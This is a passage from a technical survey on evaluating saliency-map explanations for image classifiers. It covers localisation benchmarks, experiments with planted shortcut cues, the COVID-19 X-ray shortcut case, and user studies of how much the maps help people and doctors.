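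Papers should report the uncertainty of their averages and how much the ranking varies between images, using either alpha or the share of images on which each method wins. On photographs of birds, Gomez and Mouchère found that RISE came first among four masking methods on about 60% of the images, which is more informative to a user than its average alone. Papers should also make the individual results available, since printed tables contain mistakes. For instance, *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* gives GMAR's deletion result under attention masking as 0.412 in one table and 0.445 in another. GMAR is level with Grad-SAM in the first table but behind it in the second.

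## Tests against a known or annotated answer

Removal scores are hard to judge because nobody knows the correct map. Two kinds of benchmark supply an answer to compare with. In the first, people mark where the object or disease is, and a map does well if it highlights the same place, even if the classifier relied on something else. In the second, experimenters alter the images or labels so that a network can succeed only by using a particular cue, so they know what a successful classifier relied on.

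### Regions that people have marked

The simplest localisation score is the pointing game, which checks whether the map's highest pixel lies inside the marked region. The share of images where it does is the hit rate. Intersection over union (IoU) measures overlap instead. It keeps only the map's values above some threshold, which gives a region $M$, and compares it with the marked region $G$:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap G|}{|M \cup G|}$$

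If a tumour covers 100 pixels and the map highlights 400, including the whole tumour, the IoU is 0.25. If the map highlights exactly half the tumour and nothing else, the IoU is 0.5.

Both scores test the classifier and the map together. For photographs in which someone has outlined the boat, there are four possibilities:

| Classifier uses | Map highlights | Faithful map? | Localisation score |
|---|---|---|---|
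| Boat | Boat | Yes | High |
| Boat | Water | No | Low |
| Water | Water | Yes | Low |
| Water | Boat | No | High |

A low score could therefore result from a flaw in the map or in the classifier. A high score doesn't prove that the map is faithful either, as the last row shows.

Researchers still use these scores to judge the maps and the network at the same time. *ReViT-RF*, a 2026 paper on classifying lung tumours, compares Grad-CAM maps with tumour outlines drawn by experts to assess both whether the maps are reliable and whether the network uses the nodules rather than irrelevant structures. But agreement with the outlines is evidence that the maps are reliable only if the network does use the nodules, and evidence that the network uses them only if the maps are reliable.

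In *Saliency-Bench*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) brought together eight annotated image collections, covering tasks from pet breeds to luggage checks. They measure agreement with the annotations, which they call alignment, separately from faithfulness, using IoU and the pointing game for alignment and the insertion test for faithfulness. In the terms used here, alignment is closer to plausibility.

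The annotations also differ in how well they suit the task. For the 37 breeds of cat and dog, the annotated region is the whole animal. If a network recognised a breed by its ears, a faithful map would get a low IoU because the ears are a small part of that region. In the pancreas collection, the 80 normal scans and the 281 scans with tumours come from different sources. A network could learn to tell the sources apart, and a faithful map would then score lower for showing the features it used.

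### Saliency maps and radiologists

CheXlocalize, a benchmark of chest X-rays, shows how far saliency maps fall short of human experts at locating disease. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding, such as an enlarged heart or a lung lesion, on a test set of 668 X-rays. Three other radiologists marked the same findings, and their agreement with the first two was the standard for judging the maps.

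The comparison covered Grad-CAM, its variant Grad-CAM++, Integrated Gradients, Eigen-CAM, DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation and occlusion. All seven did significantly worse than the radiologists. Grad-CAM on the DenseNet-121 network was generally the best, but its average IoU was 24.0% below the radiologists' (95% interval 18.2 to 29.6%) and its hit rate was 29.4% below (23.1 to 35.5%).

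The gap varied greatly between findings. Grad-CAM's IoU was 76.2% lower than the radiologists' for lung lesions but 128.1% higher for consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung. However, Grad-CAM's hit rate was not significantly better than the radiologists' on any finding. Radiologists often disagree about where a finding ends, and their highest average IoU was only 0.720, for enlarged hearts.

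A poor score gives little indication of its cause, as the results for support devices, such as pacemakers and tubes, show. The network detected these devices very well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.969 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). Yet the IoU was 0.163, and the map's highest pixel fell on a device in only 35.5% of cases. A coarse map can't trace a thin tube, but the network may also have recognised these patients by something other than the device.

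Larger findings had a higher IoU, while elongated or irregular ones had a lower IoU. With each feature rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the regression coefficients were 0.566 for size, −0.425 for elongation and −0.256 for irregularity. The number of separate patches had no clear effect. Grad-CAM's coarse grid is a likely reason for the effects of size and shape, because one cell of a 14-by-14 grid is about 143 pixels across on an X-ray 2,000 pixels wide.

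*SVD-Fusion CAM* found that combining several layers, including some with finer grids, raised the pointing-game score by 21 percentage points for the smallest objects but by only 1 point for the largest.

The IoU on the chest X-rays also rose with the network's confidence, with a rank correlation of 0.285 across all findings. Size may partly explain this, since large findings may be easier both to detect and to outline, and the analysis considered confidence separately from size. The correlation therefore may not mean that doctors can trust the map more when the network is confident.

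Some of the scores also depended on how the experimenters processed the maps. They smoothed the speckled maps from Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation before computing IoU, using separate X-rays to choose the filter width. The benchmark is a fair test of how well a map locates disease, but it can't show whether the classifier relies on disease.

*MedicalPatchNet*, a chest X-ray classifier designed to be explainable, uses the same benchmark and hit rate. On the ten findings, its area under the ROC curve was 0.907, against 0.908 for an ordinary network. If a classifier's map shows exactly how it reached its score, a low hit rate could only mean that the evidence it used lay outside the marked region.

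### Planting a cue in the background

Experimenters need to know what the classifier uses to separate the map's errors from the classifier's. In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang (2019) built images and networks knowing in advance that a feature should matter more in one case than in another. Yang compared maps across pairs of networks and pairs of images and found that some methods were more likely than others to highlight features that should have mattered less.

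Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, tried to determine in advance what a correct map would show. They cut birds and dogs out of photographs and put every bird in front of the sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. A convolutional network trained on these pictures had learned to use the background, since it gave backgrounds with no animal in them the matching label 97% of the time.

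They compared each map with two reference maps, using SSIM, the similarity index from the randomisation tests. The first reference gives full importance to the background and none to the animal. The second also takes account of how the explanation method itself distributes importance over the same background when no animal is present. These are the averages for some of the 15 methods, over 190 images:

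| Method | Background only | Weighted by the map of the empty background |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| LIME | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.063 | 0.89 |
| VarGrad | 0.075 | 0.98 |

A map of random numbers scored about 0.000003, and Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the methods reveal the planted background. The second column is weak evidence for this, because a method that only traced edges would draw the same trees with or without the dog, and so match its own map of the empty background. VarGrad has the best result in one column and nearly the worst in the other. This may be because its maps are dark almost everywhere, and two nearly empty maps have a high SSIM.

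A more basic problem is that the network didn't have to rely on the background alone. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) trained a network on the same data and found it accurate on the backgrounds alone, on the animals alone and on both together. A map that highlighted the dog might therefore have been right. They add that cutting a dog out of a picture leaves a dog-shaped hole, so even the background can reveal which animal was there.

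### Making the cue necessary

Zhou and colleagues solved this problem by damaging the labels. In a task with two classes, they keep each image's original label with probability $r$ and switch it otherwise. They then add a cue, such as a watermark, to every image whose new label is positive. A classifier that ignores the cue can't expect an accuracy above

$$\max(r,\, 1-r)$$

When $r = 0.5$, the original content of the photograph does not help predict the new label, so any network with accuracy well above 50% must be using the cue.

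The photographs showed pairs of bird species that are easy to confuse. The five kinds of cue were a watermark, a blurred edge, a darkened centre, a stripe with altered colours and a stripe of noise. Of 100 networks trained with $r = 0.5$, 70 reached an accuracy above 95%. The probability of guessing at least 95% of 200 test images correctly is about $10^{-44}$.

The correct map for these networks should put nearly all its importance in the region $F$ where the cue can appear. Zhou and colleagues measured the share that it put there:

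$$\text{Attr\%}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |s_i|}{\sum_i |s_i|}$$

where $s_i$ is the map's value at pixel $i$. They tested plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and a gradient-based version of SHAP. None of them consistently came close to 100%. SHAP was the best, with an average of 69% for regions covering 40% of the image. A random map would get 40%, so SHAP got about halfway from chance to the correct answer.

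The region $F$ includes every place where the cue might have been, even in images without it. A network can make a negative prediction because the watermark is missing, and a faithful map should then highlight the empty place. The maps often did worse on these images. LIME has difficulty with them because hiding part of an image can remove a watermark but not add one.

Further experiments varied the training, the cue and the labels:

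- As a network became more accurate during training, it had to rely more on the cue. Only SHAP's maps of watermarks clearly showed this.
- Larger watermarks were easier for SHAP to find. The other combinations of method and cue showed no consistent effect of visibility, so the maps offered no assurance of finding faint cues.
- With $r$ between 0.5 and 1, the original content becomes useful again. For a perfect classifier, Shapley values computed from accuracy give the cue at least $1.5 - r$ of the credit, which is 70% at $r = 0.8$. SHAP followed the expected decline for watermarks but not for other cues.

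The requirement of nearly 100% is harsh for methods that measure local sensitivity. High accuracy limits how often irrelevant pixels change the network's answer, but those pixels can still shift the score slightly. Suppose the cue covers 5% of the image, and each pixel outside it has a twentieth of the importance of a pixel inside. The cue then gets only $0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.05)$, or about 51%, of the total importance, even though it would stand out clearly on screen. This matters less for Grad-CAM and LIME, which don't measure the sensitivity of single pixels.

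### Shortcuts that the user does not suspect

Saliency maps would be more valuable if they revealed shortcuts that nobody had thought of, since a person who already suspects a watermark can remove it and run the classifier again. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether they could in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They tied one class to a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

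To check each network's reliance on the cue without using any explanation, they added the cue to images that the network had placed in other classes and recorded how often the network's prediction switched to the class tied to the cue. Networks that switched more than 85% of the time counted as relying on the shortcut. Those that switched less than 10% of the time, for every class and cue, counted as normal.

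Three comparisons use SSIM to measure the similarity between maps. The first tests whether the map of a network that uses the tag highlights only the tag, as it should. The second compares the maps of the two kinds of network on images without a tag. If these are alike, a user who never sees a tagged image gets no warning that a network uses the tag. The third measures how closely the map of a normal network resembles a map of the tag alone. A close resemblance would be a false alarm.

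| Images and method | Relies on tag: match with tag | No tag: similarity of the two networks' maps | Ignores tag: match with tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands, gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| Hands, Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Hands, Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Dogs, gradient | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| Dogs, Integrated Gradients | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.77 |
| Dogs, Guided Backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.81 |

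Guided Backpropagation was the best at highlighting a tag that the network used, despite its failures in the randomisation tests. But it also highlighted the tag when the network ignored it, as expected from a method that tends to copy the photograph. On the dog photographs, plain gradients matched the tag slightly better for the network that ignored it (0.76) than for the one that relied on it (0.71), so finding the tag in such a map is almost no evidence that the network relies on the tag.

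The middle column is harder to interpret. For gradients, a similarity of 0.37 means the two networks' maps differed quite a lot even without a tag. However, gradient maps are noisy, and maps from two normal networks trained separately might differ just as much, which none of the three comparisons tests. A user would also rarely have a normal network to compare with.

A map of an untagged image can't be expected to highlight a tag. Even a perfectly faithful method would have this limit if it explained one image at a time. Adebayo and colleagues therefore advise explaining images that contain the suspected cue, for the class tied to that cue, but this helps only when the user already suspects a cue.

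All four saliency methods failed on the blurred background, even when the experimenters knew about it. Blur has no distinctive shape, so a map can highlight the background without showing the viewer what is wrong there. The next section covers whether people notice shortcuts when they look at such maps.

None of these planted-cue experiments tested counterfactual images. The closest equivalent is Bender and Morik's comparison of counterfactual methods on classifiers with planted shortcuts.

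### Birds with removable parts

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) uses computer-drawn images to avoid the unfamiliar hole left by covering part of a real photograph. Each of its 50 invented bird species has its own combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. The software can redraw any bird without its beak, leaving everything else unchanged.

The 50,000 training images include birds with missing parts, so a bird without a beak isn't out of distribution. When such a bird could belong to several species, the training treats all of them as equally correct. This measures the effect of removing a part more cleanly than blacking out pixels does.

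To compare different kinds of explanation, Hesse and colleagues add up the map's values within each part. One of their scores is the correlation between these sums and the fall in the classifier's score when the part disappears. Another score requires the explanation to cover a set of parts that is enough to identify the species:

$$\max_i \frac{|P \cap P'_i|}{|P'_i|}$$

$P$ contains the parts that the explanation marks as important, and each $P'_i$ is a set of parts that suffices. A map that highlighted the whole bird would get a perfect score of 1, so a separate score penalises irrelevant parts.

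Removing a part cleanly doesn't always reveal whether the network uses it. If the wings or the tail would each be enough to recognise a species, removing one of them may leave the network's score for that species unchanged. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their test of single parts treats the parts as if they acted separately. Their second score allows for such redundancy, but it compares the explanation with whichever sufficient set of parts fits it best, so a map that highlights the wings and tail can get full marks even if the network uses the beak and eyes.

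Hesse and colleagues evaluated 24 combinations of network and explanation method. They caution that comparisons between different types of explanation are not entirely fair, because the scores depend on how each type is converted into a list of parts. More realistic backgrounds and textures hardly affected the results, apparently because the networks learned to ignore them. This somewhat eases the concern that the birds look artificial, but in real photographs the background often predicts the label.

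### Images with suppressor pixels

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, deliberately made the background useful without making it predictive. Their images are 64 by 64 pixels and contain a T or an L made of four square blocks, placed over a noisy background. There are four tasks with two classes each:

- In the linear task, a T appears near the top left for one class and an L near the bottom right for the other.
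- The multiplicative task uses the same places, but the shape changes the strength of the background noise.
- In the third task, the shape can appear anywhere and in four orientations.
- In the last, both shapes are always present, each either lighter or darker than the background. The class depends on whether they match.

In one version, the noise is independent from pixel to pixel. In another, the experimenters smooth the noise, so neighbouring pixels share much of it. A pixel just outside the T then helps a network estimate and cancel the noise inside the T, which makes that pixel a suppressor. A third version uses photographs as backgrounds.

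The correct answer is the set of pixels where the shapes can appear. One score is the share of the map's importance that falls on those pixels. The two shapes cover 512 of the 4,096 pixels before smoothing and slightly more after it, so a uniform map would score a little over an eighth. Another score, based on the earth mover's distance, measures how far the map's importance would have to move to reach the shapes, so it penalizes importance just outside the shapes less than importance far from them.

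Clark and colleagues tested sixteen methods, including LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation, on three types of network. The popular methods often did not do significantly better than edge detectors or random numbers, and they gave importance to pixels with no statistical connection to the class. Maps also differed greatly between types of network trained on the same task.

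Not all of these failures show that a map is unfaithful. As with the patch of sun glare, a faithful map of a network that cancels noise includes the suppressor pixels, but this test lowers the map's score for including them. Two types of network may also solve the same task differently, in which case their maps should differ. Comparing the results for independent and smoothed noise is more informative about suppressors than either result alone, because only smoothed noise creates them.

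The last task shows that even association with the label needs a careful definition. A pixel in the T is lighter than the background equally often in both classes, so its value alone does not help predict the label. Clark and colleagues still count the pixel as important because they constructed the label from the two shapes together.

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses these images again, together with brain scans containing artificial lesions. The lesions have more natural shapes, and real anatomy surrounds them. Before the final test, the researchers tuned the settings of every explanation method on separate images. This makes the comparison fairer, but it may overstate how well all the methods work in practice, because a user with an ordinary classifier has no correct maps to tune on.

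### A shortcut in COVID-19 classifiers

Shortcuts also arise without anyone planting them. In 2021, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee examined networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The images of infected and uninfected patients came from different collections, so anything that distinguished the collections also predicted the diagnosis.

The networks did much worse on images from other hospitals than on new images from the original collections. This drop revealed a problem without identifying its cause. Saliency maps suggested some causes by often highlighting areas outside the lungs, including the edges of the image and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side.

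The researchers also used a generative network to turn X-rays from one group into images resembling the other. The network changed the side markers as well as the lungs. Because it learned from the two collections, its edits show how the collections differ, but the researchers had to run the classifier on edited images to see whether a difference affected the classifier's output. They therefore also edited X-rays directly, for example by swapping the markers, and checked how the classifier responded.

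Tests at other hospitals can also miss a shortcut, because a network that relies on it will still do well if the new hospital's images contain it too. In this case, the maps and generated images helped identify specific changes to test, and the edited X-rays provided evidence that didn't depend on the maps being faithful.

### From planted cues to ordinary networks

Planted cues are usually simpler than the evidence that ordinary networks use. With $r = 0.5$, Zhou and colleagues' networks have only one useful cue, in a known region. A network trained on real photographs may combine hundreds of weak cues, and a method that finds a lone watermark might miss one that contributes a tenth of the evidence.

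A method's failure on these tests is a better guide to how it will perform elsewhere than a success is. If a method can't find the only cue that a network could have used, there is little reason to trust it on a harder case. But training on random labels could produce a network with unusual gradients, so a failure there is strong but not conclusive evidence against a method. *AttributionLab* (2023), which uses entirely synthetic settings, acknowledges that they may look primitive beside real data and networks, but defends them as a laboratory for examining methods before deployment.

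Some real cues also have no specific location in the image. Adebayo and colleagues cite a network for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner. If a scanner slightly changes the contrast of the whole picture, no highlighted region can identify that cue. Benchmarks with local cues don't test for this. Real shortcuts that researchers have confirmed independently, such as the identification codes on scanned documents, are a useful middle ground between synthetic images and cases where nobody knows the answer.

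Zhou and colleagues recommend that, before relying on a map, developers train a network that must use a known feature and check that the planned method highlights it. The feature should resemble the shortcut they worry about in size, position and visibility, since a method that finds a large white watermark may miss faint noise. Developers should also run the method on a network that ignores the feature. On Adebayo and colleagues' dog photographs, this second check would have revealed the flaw in the gradient maps, which matched the tag whether or not the network used it.

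## Studies of what people learn from the maps

A map that marks the right cue is still of little use if people draw the wrong conclusion from it. Experiments with participants measure what people conclude, and the best-known one comes from the paper that introduced LIME.

### Huskies, wolves and snow

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They picked 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier then predicted "wolf" for every one of 60 further photographs that had snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

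Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers. The classifier had got two wrong, a wolf without snow and a husky in snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered again.

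| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The experiment had no control group. Every student saw the photographs and answered the same questions twice, so some may have noticed the snow through repetition, without LIME's help. The cue was also easy to see, since snow matched the classifier's answer in all ten photographs and 12 students named it before seeing any explanation. Trust and understanding didn't always go together. Before the explanations, 17 students did not trust the classifier, so at least five of them distrusted it without having named snow.

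*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) repeated the task with proper controls. In each of three rounds, participants studied five photographs with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new ones. Half of the classifier's answers were wrong, so being able to tell a husky from a wolf was no advantage. Apart from one control group that saw no maps, each person saw one kind of map during training and none during the tests. A second control group saw maps of the visually striking parts of each photograph, made without the classifier, to control for the possibility that any coloured picture makes people pay more attention.

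The team repeated the experiment with images of leaves from two plant families that are hard to tell apart by shape, and of red foxes and kit foxes, which the classifier often confused. About 240 people took part in each of the three experiments. The table gives the average share of correct predictions over the three tests.

| Maps seen in training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
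| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Made without the classifier | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Gradient | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |
| Gradient times input | 65.7% | 79.6% | 56.7% |
| Integrated Gradients | 71.1% | 83.4% | 58.7% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| Occlusion | 74.9% | 82.6% | 55.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |

Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad did significantly better than no map for the huskies and wolves. Only gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients did for the leaves, and no map helped for the foxes. The original finding therefore holds for some saliency maps when the cue is a background, although Colin and colleagues did not test LIME.

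The maps may have failed on the foxes because a map shows where to look but not what to look for. Learning that the classifier uses the ears is little help if both foxes have ears and the difference lies in their shape. Consistent with this, maps were less useful when the highlighted parts of the two classes looked more alike. But the study had only three tasks, which differed in many other ways, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

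### Counterfactual images against heatmaps

A counterfactual image could supply the missing information by showing how the ears would have to change. In *GANterfactual*, Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022) compared all three families of explanation on a network that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. They randomly assigned each of 118 people, only eight of whom had experience in health care, to one kind of explanation. One group saw heatmaps from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), another saw LIME's five highest-ranked superpixels, and the third saw counterfactual images from a generative network trained to change the classifier's answer.

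Participants saw 12 X-rays, half of which the classifier had got wrong. For each one, they used a slider to fade the X-ray into its explanation, predicted the classifier's answer, and then learned what it had actually answered. Afterwards they described what they thought the classifier looked for and filled in questionnaires. The table gives the counterfactual group's lead as Cohen's $d$, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation.

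| Measure | Lead over LRP | Lead over LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the classifier's answers | 1.47 | 1.55 |
| Describing what it looks for | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Satisfaction with the explanations | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Trust in the classifier | 0.58 | Not significant |

The counterfactual group's advantages in prediction are very large. If results are normally distributed, a $d$ of 1.5 means that the average person in that group did better than about 93% of the other group.

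Mertes and colleagues think counterfactual images have this advantage partly because of how pneumonia looks on an X-ray. It appears as cloudiness in parts of the lungs that look clear in a healthy person. A heatmap marks those parts whether or not the person has pneumonia, while a counterfactual image makes them cloudier or clearer. The advantage might be smaller for a task that depends on whether an object is present or where it is.

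Mertes and colleagues also left negative values out of the heatmaps because those values had confused people in a pilot study with ten participants. If every map had shown evidence for pneumonia in one colour and evidence against it in another, people might have been able to judge from the balance of colours whether the classifier had predicted pneumonia.

Counterfactual images may have led in prediction simply because they reveal the classifier's answer. Each one shows the opposite of that answer, so if the lungs became clearer as the slider moved, the classifier had presumably answered "pneumonia". Anyone who noticed this could predict the answer without understanding the classifier. Colin and colleagues hid the maps during their tests to prevent this.

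The lead in describing the classifier is also open to question. Mertes and colleagues gave full marks for mentioning cloudiness because the training labels were based on it, but they did not check separately that the classifier relied on it. People who had seen heatmaps often mentioned the abdomen, the spine or the armpits, which earned no marks. Some of them may have been describing the classifier correctly, since the COVID-19 networks in the previous section seemed to use areas outside the lungs.

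In *CX-ToM* (Akula, Wang and colleagues, 2021), participants studied 25 photographs and then predicted a network's answers for eight new ones. They saw no explanations during the test, and one group never saw any. The counterfactual method in this table, from Goyal and colleagues, swaps regions between two photographs.

| Explanation | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.4% | 28.1% |
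| Grad-CAM | 29.2% | 39.1% |
| LRP | 31.1% | 51.1% |
| LIME | 46.1% | 42.1% |
| Counterfactual regions | 50.9% | 64.5% |

Counterfactuals again outperformed the other methods, except for one that Akula and colleagues developed themselves. That method, which names the features to add or remove, did best. But each group had only 12 non-experts or five experts. LIME scored higher than LRP among non-experts and lower among experts, and the nine-point difference among experts is about four answers out of 40.

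Instead of a heatmap or a counterfactual image, a user can look at many images along with the classifier's scores for them. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) used a grid of 50 images sorted by score as its control. The images showed two kinds of computer-drawn animals, which differed in the position of their legs. The researchers also linked the animals' colour and the shape of their blocks to the class, but not their posture or the background. They changed one attribute at a time to measure how much each affected the classifier.

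Participants judged whether each attribute was relevant to the classifier. After exclusions, 71 people had used the grid and 62 had used the counterfactual images. The table shows the share of correct judgements.

| Attribute | Grid of images | Counterfactual images |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the legs | 85.9% | 100% |
| Colour | 59.2% | 82.3% |
| Shape of the blocks | 93.0% | 90.3% |
| Posture | 70.4% | 71.0% |
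| Background | 95.8% | 79.0% |
| All five | 80.8% | 84.5% |

The overall difference was not significant. Counterfactual images made the colour bias easier to find but misled some people about the background, because the generated images changed its colour slightly. Of the 21 people who mentioned this change, 12 concluded that the background was relevant. (They were not entirely wrong. Changing the background did flip the classifier's answer in 2.6% of cases, compared with 3.9% for the shape of the blocks, but in no consistent direction.)

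A third group saw highlighted regions for patterns found automatically inside the network. They got 32% right, while guessing would be expected to get 50%. Many expected a relevant feature to always be highlighted in full. They also couldn't tell from a highlighted animal whether its colour, shape or posture mattered.

### Deciding whether to believe the classifier

Users of a classifier often need to know whether a particular answer is right. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 people to accept or reject a network's label for each photograph. Everyone saw the label and the network's confidence in it. One group saw nothing else, and the others also saw one of the following:

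- a Grad-CAM map
- a map from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the small area that best preserves the class score
- a map from a program that finds the main object in a photograph without using the classifier
- the three most similar training photographs from the predicted class

| Additional information | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
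| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map of the main object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Similar photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, people did significantly better with similar photographs than with Grad-CAM, and no better with Grad-CAM than with the map made without the classifier. On dog breeds, they did significantly worse with Extremal Perturbation or similar photographs than with the confidence score alone.

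The choice of test images may explain part of that harm. The classifier was wrong on two thirds of them, including a third to which the researchers had added adversarial noise. Nguyen and colleagues found that people with explanations generally accepted more of the labels, except those who saw the map of the main object. Suppose an explanation teaches people nothing about the classifier but raises the share of labels they accept, right or wrong, from 70% to 80%. When two thirds of the labels are wrong, the share of correct decisions falls from 43% to 40%. When only a fifth are wrong, it rises from 62% to 68%.

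The results changed when Nguyen and colleagues left out the adversarial images and weighted the rest by how often such cases occur in practice. People shown similar photographs then did best on dogs, scoring 82.9%, just above the 81.1% from automatically accepting every label above a fixed confidence. On ImageNet, people shown any of the three kinds of map did 6 to 8 percentage points better than the automatic rule. One of these maps was made without the classifier, so much of that gain can't have come from information about the classifier. The confidence score alone accounted for 4 points.

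Showing people any explanation tended to make them agree with the network's mistakes on adversarial pictures of dogs. The heatmaps marked a broad part of the dog's body without showing which feature identified the breed.

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) studied misplaced belief in more detail, with 950 participants. They hid the names of the classes so that participants had to rely on the explanations. In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether it was correct. With Grad-CAM maps of birds, participants believed 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones. If half the predictions are correct, they would be right 52.6% of the time, only slightly better than chance. With photographs from ImageNet, they believed 70.8% of the correct predictions and 55.2% of the wrong ones.

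Kim and colleagues found that people believe many wrong predictions that come with a map, and they attribute this to confirmation bias. However, their study had no group without explanations, because the class names were hidden and such a group would have had no basis for judging the predictions. The results therefore don't show that the maps convinced people. Nguyen and colleagues' experiment with adversarial dog images provides better evidence of that, because it could compare people who had explanations with people who had only the confidence score.

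In a second task, participants saw four possible classes, each with its own map, and chose the one they thought was correct. With Grad-CAM maps, they chose the right class 71.2% of the time for birds that the network had classified correctly. For birds that it had misclassified, when a user most needs a warning, they were right 26.4% of the time, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

### Whether automatic scores predict usefulness

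Studies with people take time and money, so researchers would like to predict their results with automatic scores. So far the scores have been poor predictors. Colin and colleagues compared deletion results with how much each method helped people, and found a weak relationship that may have been inverse. Nguyen and colleagues correlated three localisation scores with people's accuracy. The correlations were between 0.15 and 0.22 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet and between −0.12 and 0.07 for everything else. Their study used only photographs that the network had classified correctly, so it doesn't show whether the scores predict how well a method helps people catch the network's mistakes. Kim and colleagues also found almost no correlation between localisation scores and people's confidence in a prediction.

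In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) compared opinions, performance and automatic scores in a single experiment. The 166 participants were graduates in information or communication technology, and each saw maps from Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation or LIME. For each of 12 ImageNet classes, participants studied three photographs with maps, estimated the network's accuracy on that class, and predicted which of six other photographs the network would classify correctly.

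| Measure | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Trust in the classifier (1 to 5) | 3.22 | 3.19 | 3.27 |
| Error in estimated accuracy (percentage points) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.874 |
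| Share of the map inside the object's box | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

Satisfaction and trust did not differ significantly between the groups. Grad-CAM led to significantly better estimates of accuracy than LIME or Guided Backpropagation, and to fewer wrong predictions than LIME. Yet Guided Backpropagation had the best result on four of seven automatic scores, including deletion. Before collecting data, Kares and colleagues had predicted that users would do best with Guided Backpropagation. The same method produced nearly the same map for an X-ray after Adebayo and colleagues randomised the whole network.

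The study also tested whether people judged the network better on classes whose maps had better scores. For deletion and the share of the map inside the box, they did with two of the three methods. For several other scores, people did worse on the classes with better-scoring maps. Each result is based on only 12 classes, so a few unusual classes could have produced it.

Every group in the experiment saw maps, so the results can't show that any of the three methods helped. A standard ResNet-50, the kind of network used here, classifies about three quarters of ImageNet photographs correctly. Unless the selected photographs were unusually hard, a participant who always answered "correct" would have been wrong about a quarter of the time, less often than the average participant in any group.

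The automatic scores may still measure faithfulness, even though they correlate poorly with how much the maps help people. A deletion score measures how a map relates to the classifier, and a faithful map can still be too complicated for people to use. A better deletion score is not evidence that a method will help people.

### Studies with doctors

Doctors generally rate heatmaps well in questionnaires, according to *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review. Measurements of doctors' performance with heatmaps are less encouraging. In one of the more rigorous studies in the review, 35 neurosurgeons were 82.5% accurate by themselves and 87.7% accurate with a program's prediction. Adding SmoothGrad maps raised their accuracy only to 88.5%, and when the maps prompted them to change their minds, the change was wrong 31% of the time.

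More specific explanations may work better. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images of melanomas and harmless moles. Their balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on moles) was 2.8 percentage points higher with a program that gave detailed explanations suited to dermatology than with one that gave none. Their eye movements suggested that they made more mental effort when they disagreed with the program.

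The size of a reported benefit depends heavily on what the researchers compare. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists read 912 images without Grad-CAM and then again with it. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and their reading time fell by about a quarter. But they were seeing each image for the second time, which could account for much of the drop in reading time. The heatmap may also have shown them where the program had found a tumour, and a plain arrow might have been just as useful.

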